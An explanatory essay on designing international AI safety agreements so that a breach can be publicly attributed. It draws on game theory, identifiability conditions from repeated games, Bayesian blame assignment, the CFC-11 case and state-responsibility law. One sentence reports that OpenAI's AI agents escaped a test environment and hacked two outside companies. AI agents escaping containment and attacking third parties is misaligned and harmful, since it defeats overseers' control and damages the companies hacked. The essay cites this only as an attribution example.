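# Designing multilateral AI agreements so that a breach can be publicly attributed

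## What AI agreements exist and what it takes to blame a party for breaking one

In an AI safety agreement, companies or governments promise to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence. A few of these agreements are laws or treaties, but most so far are public pledges. A pledge restrains a party (a company or state that has accepted its obligations) only if that party expects others to notice a breach and be able to prove it. Public attribution means proving which party broke the agreement, using evidence that the other parties and outsiders can see and have reason to believe.

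Suppose four frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, jointly announce that none of them will start a large new training run for six months. Three keep to the pause. The fourth rents a data centre abroad through a subsidiary and trains a model there, while telling reporters that it has paused. After the six months, it releases a model well ahead of the others and credits a new method. The other three suspect a lie but can't prove it, since developers do sometimes find better methods. They will probably refuse to join the next pause that anyone proposes.

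### Training, running and evaluating a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time while thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data over weeks or months. The initial stage of training is called pretraining. Running a model means using the finished weights to respond to users' requests. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do, including any abilities its developer does not want it to have, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

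Most proposals for international agreements would limit one of two things. The more common is compute, the computing power used to train a model, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders might be able to measure it. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They also become outdated, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability as methods improve. One draft treaty in the review would have its members meet at least once a year to reset the threshold.

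The alternative is to limit capability itself, with obligations that begin when a model reaches a set level of measured ability. This is closer to what people fear, but the measurements are poor. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in how testers word a question can change a model's score considerably. They also cite a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

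### Why hidden cheating can prevent an agreement

Developers A and B in the example face a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory model in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The points in the example are invented.

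| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used this model to describe the AI industry in 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone.

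An agreement is supposed to move both players to the top left corner. Whether they sign depends on what each believes about the other. Suppose A intends to comply and believes B will secretly race with probability q. Signing gives A an average of 3(1 − q) points, because A gets 3 if B complies and 0 if B cheats. Without an agreement, both race and A gets 1, so signing is worth it for A only if 3(1 − q) is more than 1, which means q is below two-thirds.

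A company that slows alone may lose its investors and its best staff as well as its lead. Replacing A's 0 with −5 to reflect those losses lowers the limit on q to one quarter. A would then turn down a deal that B had a 70 percent chance of keeping, even though both would be better off if B kept it. This can happen without anyone cheating. OpenAI complained of a similar problem in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, and that its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost".

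The labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, has argued that a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would reduce each country's strategic advantage only slightly and might add a great deal of safety. If he is right, racing past a rival that has slowed down may be worth 2 points instead of 4, because the danger outweighs the gain. Each side then prefers to slow down as long as the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game. Neither side is tempted to cheat, but each may still race out of fear that the other will. With 0 back in the table, A does better by racing if it thinks B is more likely than not to race. Checks on compliance are useful in either game, because they deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma and reassure each side in an assurance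 game. An outsider will struggle to tell which game the labs are playing, since a company that planned to cheat would also say that it preferred safety.

### From breach to consequence

Five things have to happen for a party to face consequences for breaking an agreement. First, the party commits a breach, meaning that it does what the text forbids or fails to do what the text requires. Second, somebody detects that a breach has occurred. Third, somebody attributes it to a particular actor. Fourth, the finding becomes public, with evidence. Fifth, others respond with a fine or a trade measure, or by resuming the AI race themselves. The process can fail at any of these steps, and each kind of failure occurred in 2026, though not all of the cases involved a formal agreement.

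If an agreement has no written text, there is nothing definite to breach. On 19 November 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to the US, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI), no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The two governments also described it differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out autonomous AI for "major military actions", while the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke in general terms of keeping AI under human control. If either army let an AI system choose its targets, the other government could complain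 but could not cite a clause that had been broken.

Detection fails when no outsider can see the conduct. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, argues that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the day the run begins. The blogger still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is decent evidence of a delay, but it doesn't confirm the dates.

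In computer security, victims often detect an attack without learning who carried it out. A cyberattack in November 2026 forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI tools had enabled the attack, but the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). No agreement covered the attack. If one had, Britain would have had proof of a breach without knowing which party to accuse.

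Even when someone knows who broke an agreement, the public may not find out. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The public learned whose agents they were from OpenAI itself. A developer that had promised its rivals to prevent such escapes would have had a strong reason to say nothing. A government may also know who cheated but be unable to prove it publicly without exposing an informant.

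Sometimes a breach is publicly known but has no consequences. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and an outside auditor, but the Associated Press reported at the time that the accord is voluntary. A signatory that openly ignored it would suffer damage to its reputation at most.

These weaknesses multiply. Let p be the chance that all four later steps succeed after a breach, and L the number of points the cheat loses from the response. In the payoff table, cheating on an honest partner is then worth 4 − pL on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, so honesty is the better choice only if pL is greater than 1. Suppose each step works four times out of five. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, and the response has to take about 2.4 points from the cheat to cancel a gain of 1. If L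 is close to zero, as it may be for a voluntary pledge, even perfect detection will not make honesty the better choice.

How small L is for a pledge is debatable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that reputation strongly influences AI companies. He says that people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the firms they turned down, and that those firms then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's recruiting, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. Timing also matters, because WPXI quotes Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An investigation that takes a year may identify the right party long after that party has benefited from the lead it gained through the breach.

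### Breach, defection and withdrawal

In game theory, a player who races while the other slows has defected. A party to an agreement defects when it takes an advantage the agreement was meant to rule out, so it can defect without breaching the text. For instance, experts disagree on whether a compute threshold should count only pretraining or also the later work that enhances a finished model. Under a treaty that counted only pretraining, a developer could keep pretraining just below the threshold, use its remaining chips for the later work, and reach the capability the treaty was meant to prevent without a breach. Anthropic's rules have a similar weakness. The company has said that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it exempts safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic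 itself decides which research counts as safety work.

A party can also breach an agreement without gaining anything, as when a company files a required report two days late. The parties will soon lose patience with an inspector who treats a late report like a secret training run. But an inspector who looks only for breaches of the text will miss a developer that stays just within its limits.

A party that withdraws, by contrast, says openly that it will no longer be bound, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after the required six months' notice. The other parties don't have to detect anything or identify who is responsible, and they can start preparing on the day of the notice. The payoff table gives a rough estimate of what A gains by cheating in secret instead. A gets 1 if it withdraws, because B goes back to racing, but 4 if it cheats in secret,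 because B keeps slowing down for as long as it doesn't find out. The 3-point difference comes entirely from concealment, so a party with no reason to leave an agreement openly may still have a reason to break it secretly.

### What exists in December 2026

Existing AI agreements differ mainly in who checks compliance. The table leaves out broad statements of principle, such as those of the OECD (2019), UNESCO (2021) and the G7 (2023), because they are too general for anyone to prove a breach.

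| Agreement | Binds | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit (2024) | Companies that signed | To publish their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below them | The companies themselves |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | To assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models, and to report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
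| EU code of practice for such models (2025) | Companies that chose to sign | To meet the Act's duties in a set way | The AI Office |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six US companies | Internal controls and outside audit | Auditors |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | Two governments | To meet about AI's risks and benefits, and to keep a channel for incidents | Nobody |

Of these, only the EU's law lets a public authority fine a developer. It binds companies, not states, and it doesn't cap the compute used in training. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold given by Scholefield and colleagues, takes on extra duties but may continue.

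The US-China entry has little substance, and the two governments described it differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied the first text but not the second. The difference matters little here, but a similar discrepancy in a limit on training would give each side its own idea of what counts as a breach. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel.

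No agreement in force between states limits frontier training, and none came closer to being signed in late 2026. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without binding rules. Its members agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and that accord would cover weapons, not the training of models. Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Burnham's four proposed guardrails, listed in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), include human control, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, but not a cap on training. Amodei ranked a ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible deal that rival governments might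 reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI as among the hardest. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

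## Knowing that someone cheated and knowing who

If governments or companies agree to limit training, much of their evidence about one another will be indirect. Suppose labs A, B and C promise not to start a large training run, and they set up a shared alarm that tracks something all three affect, such as the world price of advanced chips. A secret run would push the price up, but so might a factory fire or higher demand for gaming hardware. When the alarm sounds, the labs have some reason to think one of them cheated, but they can't tell which. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in business partnerships and price-fixing cartels, and have worked out fairly precisely what kind of evidence solves it.

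### Detectable and identifiable breaches

Each party i chooses an action, and the list of everyone's actions is the profile a. Everyone then sees a signal y, which depends partly on a and partly on chance. The probability of seeing y given a is p(y|a).

A breach by party i is detectable if it changes the probability of at least one signal y compared with when everyone complies. Breaches by parties i and j are identifiable if p(y | only i cheats) differs from p(y | only j cheats) for at least one y. Both definitions concern what a long series of signals would reveal, and a single signal may still mislead.

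The invented figures below describe the shared alarm.

| What the labs do | Chance of alarm | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only A cheats | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only B cheats | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only C cheats | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Cheating by any lab is detectable because it raises the chance of an alarm from 0.1 to 0.6, but the cheater isn't identifiable because the rows for A, B and C are the same.

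Now suppose the alarm is more sensitive to B and sounds with probability 0.9 when B cheats. The rows for A and B differ, so the simple definition of identifiability is met. But if B cheats in a random five months out of eight, the average monthly chance of an alarm is 0.1 + (5/8 × 0.8) = 0.6, the same as when A cheats every month. A stricter condition is therefore needed to tell parties apart when they can cheat intermittently.

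### The rank conditions

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, published in 1994 by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, proves a folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's moves. A folk theorem shows that players who meet repeatedly, and who care enough about the future, can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Earlier versions mostly assumed that players see each other's moves perfectly.

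The conditions use a table of probabilities, or matrix, for each party. Party i's matrix has one row for each action i can take, with the other parties' actions held fixed, and one column for each value of the signal. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others.

- **Individual full rank:** party i's matrix has rank |A_i|, the number of actions open to i. No mixture of i's other actions can then imitate any one of them, so every deviation by i leaves a statistical trace.
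- **Pairwise full rank:** stacking i's matrix on top of j's gives a matrix of rank |A_i| + |A_j| − 1. The 1 comes off because the row in which both parties do as they promised appears twice.
- **Pairwise identifiability:** the rank of the stacked matrix equals the rank of i's matrix plus the rank of j's, minus 1. This is weaker, because it lets some deviations go unseen. It requires only that the visible traces of i's deviations never look like those of j's.

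Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, describe the pairwise condition as requiring that deviations by i and by j produce different distributions of public outcomes. The shared alarm doesn't meet this condition. Stacking the matrices of A and B gives four rows, only two of them distinct, so the rank is 2 when it should be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Making the alarm more sensitive to B doesn't help, since a matrix with two columns can't have a rank above 2. The labs need a signal with more than two possible outcomes. A separate alarm for each lab would be enough, because each lab's cheating would make its own alarm more likely and so produce a different distribution of outcomes from the other's.

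The theorem shows that if the conditions hold and the parties are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, that includes an outcome very close to permanent compliance. An agreement that doesn't meet the conditions may still survive, but it will usually leave its honest members worse off than one that does.

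### When only the total is visible

Bengt Holmström published the standard analysis of joint signals in 1982. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) sets out the model, in which each member of a team chooses how hard to work and sees the team's total output but not anyone else's effort. Suppose a team has three members, and working adds 3 to the output but takes effort worth 2 to the member who does it. The team does best if all three work. But if they split the output equally, each gets back only 1 of the 3 they add, so each does better by slacking. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members solves this problem in general.

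The reason is that the signal is joint. To deter a member from slacking, the rule must make that member lose about as much as the team loses from it. When nobody can tell who slacked, all three members have to lose that amount, so their combined penalty is about three times the damage, and the excess has to leave the team. One such rule pays each member 3 if output reaches 9 and pays nobody otherwise. A slacker then saves 2 and loses 3, so all three work. But if output came to 6, the members would be tempted to share the 6 units they were supposed to give up. The threat is more believable if an outsider keeps the money. An AI agreement could copy this with deposits that all the labs forfeit to a third party after an alarm.

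Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that, even in theory, Holmström's group penalty gets the right effort from people who are indifferent to risk but not generally from people who dislike it. Rasmusen also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result. Of the contracts that keep the money inside the team, this one works in the most cases, but it would be hard to persuade governments to accept it.

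Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price also moves with demand, which no firm observes directly. The firms set a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to their non-cartel output for a fixed period, then restrict output again.

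A firm that secretly overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together when the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from that added risk. No firm in the model cheats, and every firm knows this, so they all attribute a fall in price to weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices. In one example by Green and Porter, a trade association circulates weekly prices, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then spends about ten weeks a year in price wars, even though no firm cheats.

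Green and Porter deliberately excluded individual punishment from this model. The firms sell the same product in a single market, so even if they suspected one member, they couldn't punish it alone. Green and Porter thought the model fit American rail freight in the 1880s well. They also argued that a price war shouldn't be taken as evidence that a cartel has collapsed, since price wars may be what holds it together. Similarly, if AI labs abandoned a pause for three months after an ambiguous alarm, that wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated.

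Suppose cheating gains one of the three labs 1 point, as in the payoff table for labs that slow down or race, and every lab loses P points after an alarm. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 0.5, so the cheating lab loses an extra 0.5P on average, and P must be at least 2 to cancel the gain. The alarm also sounds in one period out of ten when everyone complies. With P at 2, each honest lab then loses an average of 0.2 points per period, or 0.6 for the three together, and nobody receives those points. The labs could reduce this loss by agreeing to a milder limit, since they would gain less by cheating and P could be smaller. Cartels in this model similarly give up some profit in normal times so that they need fewer and shorter price wars.

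### Making one party pay

The loss can largely disappear when there is separate evidence on each party. Naghizadeh and Liu studied firms that agree to share information about their security breaches, though each firm would rather conceal its own. An outside monitor publishes a rating for each firm. The rating can be wrong, but it is more likely to flag a firm that conceals information than an honest one. They checked that these ratings satisfy the rank conditions, so patient firms can come close to full disclosure.

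In their two-firm example, if the monitor flags only one firm, that firm gives up future profit to the other. If the monitor flags both or neither, nothing changes. With the firms weighted equally, the formulas reduce to a transfer of g/(h − f), where g is what a firm gains by cheating, h is the chance that the monitor flags a cheater, and f is the chance that it flags an honest firm. An honest firm facing an honest partner pays as often as it receives, so on average it loses nothing. With h = 0.7, f = 0.05 and g = 1, the transfer is about 1.5 points. A poor monitor with h = 0.55 and f = 0.45 would require a transfer of 10. In an AI agreement, a flagged lab might give part of its permitted compute to the others for a few months.

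Transfers don't work with a shared alarm that doesn't identify who set it off. A rule that moved points from A to B whenever the alarm sounded would deter A from cheating, but would also give B a reason to set it off. Pairwise identifiability, which means that for every pair of parties a breach by one can be distinguished from a breach by the other, removes this difficulty. In an *Erratum* that repairs a proof in their 1994 paper, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin show that under this condition, if some scheme of rewards can make compliance worthwhile, then a scheme that balances one party's loss with another's gain can too.

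Weaker evidence can also help. *How to share it out* (2017) finds that a noisy ranking of members' efforts allows a solution to Holmström's team problem, even though the ranking doesn't measure how much anyone did. Holmström's working paper, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981), explains that rankings are useful because comparing members reveals information about each one, not because competition has value in itself. Labs that would never let an inspector record their exact chip use might accept one who reported only which of them had used the most.

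*Mediated partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) relaxes the requirement further. For each profitable deviation, the partners need only some way of behaving that lets the evidence show that a particular member is innocent. A mediator can ask for different behaviour at different times to expose different deviations. In the three-lab example, a mediator might ask A to switch off its largest data centre for a month. If the shared alarm still sounded as often as before, A would be an unlikely culprit, and suspicion would fall on B and C. A would lose a month of work to clear its name, which is a small loss if the alternative is the end of the agreement.

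### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems assume that the parties are patient. A threat to stop cooperating next year has little effect on a lab that expects one training run to decide the race. No one knows exactly how patient the labs are, either. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) requires strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high level of patience, so players don't need to know the exact level. Under this stricter test, its results support fewer outcomes and require stronger identifiability assumptions than those from 1994.

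The parties must also know the probabilities. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require observing labs that were certainly complying with a training limit. Nobody has done this, so a figure such as 0.1 would have to come from a model or an expert's guess. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) proves a folk theorem for players who are unsure both of the payoffs and of how signals relate to actions. The theorem relies on identifiability conditions instead of known probabilities, so cooperation is possible in principle without exact error rates, but the evidence must still distinguish one party's breach from another's.

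The signal must also be public, meaning that every party sees it, so that they can begin and end a punishment together. Only some parties see a private signal, such as a phone call that one government intercepted. That government may be certain that A cheated, but if it starts punishing A on its own, the others can't distinguish the punishment from cheating. In the second half of their paper, Naghizadeh and Liu drop the public monitor and let each firm form a private opinion of the others. Cooperation remains possible if the firms also have a platform for reporting those opinions.

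However, a report of a breach may have to pass through the party that cheated. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), Benso considers players who see only their neighbours' moves and can talk only to their neighbours. Cooperation can be sustained if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the rest connected. Suppose the US sees what Britain does, Britain sees what France does, and the US and France have no contact except through Britain. Britain could suppress or invent any news that passed between them. A second route between the US and France would let each check what Britain had passed on.

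At a given level of patience, an agreement with twice as many members needs roughly twice as much information to sustain cooperation. This follows from results in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), which lets the number of players, N, their patience, δ, and the amount of information in the signal, K, change together. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit, players do little better than they would by following short-term interest. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, cooperation is possible, and random audits can support it, with every player facing the same chance of inspection in each period. Frontier AI has an advantage in this respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

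Finally, these theorems assume that only one party deviates at a time. If A and B ran a secret project together, the pattern of alarms might fit neither of them alone. There is also no general method for checking whether a set of rules would reveal who cheated. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) reports that when players are unsure of the state of the game itself, no algorithm can determine in every case whether everyone will learn the deviator's identity. The paper does give an algorithm for games in which players are unsure only of one another's moves, which is another reason to keep an agreement's rules simple.

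### Three labs and four alarms

Suppose observers initially think there is an 85 percent chance that nobody is cheating and, for each lab, a 5 percent chance that it is the only one cheating. Then the shared alarm sounds. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of an alarm in that case.

For "nobody" this gives 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, and for each lab 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The four results add up to 0.175. Dividing each result by that total gives about 49 percent for "nobody" and about 17 percent for each lab. It's now slightly more likely than not that someone cheated, but anyone who accused A would probably be wrong.

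Further shared alarms don't identify the cheater. If any cheating is by the same lab throughout and each alarm is an independent test, a third alarm in a row lowers the probability that nobody cheated to about 3 percent. The observers are then nearly certain of a breach, but the probability that any particular lab cheated is still about 32 percent. No number of shared alarms can raise it above one third.

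Suppose each lab also has its own alarm, which sounds with probability 0.7 if that lab cheats and 0.05 if it doesn't. After a single shared alarm, only A's own alarm sounds. If A cheated, the chance of this pattern is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.63. If nobody cheated, it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. If B cheated, A's alarm was false and B's failed, so the chance is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.014, and it is the same for C. Multiplying these chances by 0.03 for each lab and 0.085 for nobody, then dividing A's result by the sum of all four, gives a probability of about 80 percent that A cheated.

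| What observers have seen | Nobody | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One shared alarm | 49% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Three shared alarms | 3% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| One shared alarm, then A's own | 16% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| The same, then a second independent alarm on A | 1% | 98% | under 1% | under 1% |

The shared alarm is evidence that someone cheated, and A's own alarm links the cheating to A. If A's alarm had sounded while the shared one was out of service, the probability that A cheated would have been only 44 percent, and the probability that nobody did, 54 percent.

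### The risk of accusing an innocent lab

If there is an 80 percent chance that A cheated, an accusation against A has a one in five chance of being wrong. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that nobody cheated. Whether 80 percent is enough depends on the standard of proof, which may be lower for requesting an inspection than for imposing a sanction.

The risk of a false accusation builds up when checks are frequent. Suppose the parties test every quarter and accuse a lab whenever the shared alarm and that lab's alarm alone both sound. If all three labs always comply, this happens in about 1.4 percent of quarters, which gives about a 42 percent chance of at least one false accusation over ten years. Requiring a second independent alarm on the same lab cuts that ten-year chance to under 3 percent, but it also lowers the quarterly chance of accusing a lab that cheats from 38 percent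 to 27 percent. The penalty needed to cancel a gain of 1 point from cheating therefore rises from about 2.7 points to about 3.8.

The second alarm also has to be independent of the first. Two analysts who read the same satellite image tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Different audiences can also draw different conclusions from the same alarms. An ally of A might start out believing there is only a 1 percent chance that A cheated and an 89 percent chance that nobody did. After both the shared alarm and A's own alarm went off, the ally would put the chance that A cheated at about 44 percent and could honestly say that the case was unproven. An attribution therefore needs more evidence to persuade A's allies than to persuade its rivals.

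Good records can reduce the danger. In *Identifying the Deviator*, Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) imagine Alice and Bob taking turns to toss a coin and report the result. Each head moves a marker one step right and each tail moves it one step left. With fair coins, the marker is certain to return to its starting point eventually. If it never does, an observer who sees only the reported tosses can work out who cheated, provided that only one of them did. The cheat has to keep making up for the honest player's random moves, and this shows in the record.

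Alon and colleagues prove a general version. If n honest players would miss their joint target with probability less than ε, there is a rule for assigning blame under which the chance that the target is missed and an innocent player is blamed is at most 2√((n − 1)ε). For three labs and ε = 0.1, that limit is 89 percent, which is too high to be useful. To lower it to 5 percent, the labs would need a test that honest parties fail only about once in 3,200 attempts. The observer must also see each player's moves separately, which the shared alarm doesn't allow. The general proof shows that a suitable rule exists but doesn't construct one.

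### CFC-11

Between 2018 and 2019, atmospheric scientists went from detecting unexpected CFC-11 emissions in global measurements to tracing some of them to a region. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that nearly every country later joined, required its parties to phase out production by 2010. The parties had reported almost no production since 2006.

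In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring sites had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half, to less than it should have been if nobody was making the gas. A simple model estimated that emissions had risen by about 25 percent, or 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation could have caused part of the slowdown, and more detailed models suggested that the true rise might be as little as half as large. Montzka and colleagues concluded that old foam and equipment were an unlikely source and that someone was probably making the gas again.

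Global concentration reflects everyone's combined emissions, so it can reveal a breach without showing who is responsible. The gap between northern and southern concentrations had widened by half, which pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere. Other evidence suggested eastern Asia, but that was far from enough to name a country.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from an area that emits the gas, a station downwind records a spike above the background level. The team used computer models of the weather to trace the air back to its source, and combined many spikes recorded under different winds into a map of emissions. They could distinguish emissions from China and Japan because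 the changing wind carried them to the stations on different days. The team found that eastern mainland China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

The team couldn't attribute the rest. It found no significant increase in other places with suitable stations, but large parts of the world had none, and the two Asian stations couldn't detect emissions from western China well. The team also couldn't identify a factory. The treaty restricts production, but the team measured gas that had escaped into the air, so it had to infer new production. Investigators on the ground later supplied some of the missing detail. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Blowing It* that 18 companies in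 ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 in foam.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, according to a 2021 estimate by Montzka and colleagues. A companion study by Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. Publicity and the Chinese inspections that followed it probably helped. But Park's team found that emissions of two related chemicals in the region had started falling one to two years before those of CFC-11, so production may have been declining before the first paper appeared.

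The scientists had advantages that AI inspectors will lack. CFC-11 drifts across borders, lasts for decades and has no large natural source, so foreign stations could measure it without China's permission. Chips doing forbidden training emit nothing so distinctive, although outsiders can observe some of their heat and power use. The scientists also had more time. They traced the gas to eastern China about six years after emissions began to rise, whereas Amodei estimates that the leading AI companies are only months apart.

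## Which party answers when a company or an AI agent breaks the rule

The investigators who traced CFC-11 to eastern China found companies using it to make foam. That didn't settle whether China itself had broken a promise, which depends on whether a government is responsible for what companies on its territory do. The rule that decides this is called imputation. If an agreement doesn't include one, the default rule of international law applies, and it is lenient towards governments. An inspector can therefore prove which company trained a forbidden model and still have no case against any state. Lawyers often call imputation "attribution" too, which makes it easy to confuse finding out who broke the rule with finding that a state is responsible.

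### What a state answers for by default

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the default rules in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles aren't a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, but they draw heavily on earlier court rulings and government practice. Under these rules a state answers for its officials and for people who act on its behalf, but not for its citizens and companies merely because of their nationality. The Commission explains in its commentary that this limits responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and respects the independence of people who act on their own behalf.

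Article 4 covers the state's own organs at every level. A defence ministry that trains a forbidden model puts its state in breach, and so does a provincial government that trains one against the national government's wishes. Article 5 adds private bodies to which the law gives governmental powers, but only when they use those powers. If a railway company has its own police, for example, only the policing counts as an act of the state. Similarly, if a government let a cloud company license training runs, an improper licence would be the state's act, but a forbidden run by the company for its own business would not.

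Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. It would matter most for private AI developers, but its test is hard to meet. In the 1980s the United States funded and supported the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that this support didn't make all the contras' acts attributable to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", although it was deciding a different legal question. Under the stricter test, a government could give a developer money, chips and contracts without answering for the developer's training runs. Even owning the company isn't enough, unless the government uses its ownership to bring about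 the particular run or the company is exercising public powers.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders announced that the occupation would continue, and the Court held that from then on the occupation was an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone isn't enough, so a government that congratulated a company on a forbidden model wouldn't be responsible for the training. It probably would be if it declared the training run part of its national AI programme.

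Governments can't plead that the conduct was legal under domestic law, and under Article 7 they can't plead that an official disobeyed orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national and, when they failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. In 1898 the Spanish government had justified such a rule on the grounds that outsiders would usually have no practical way of proving whether an official had acted on orders.

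### Failing to prevent it

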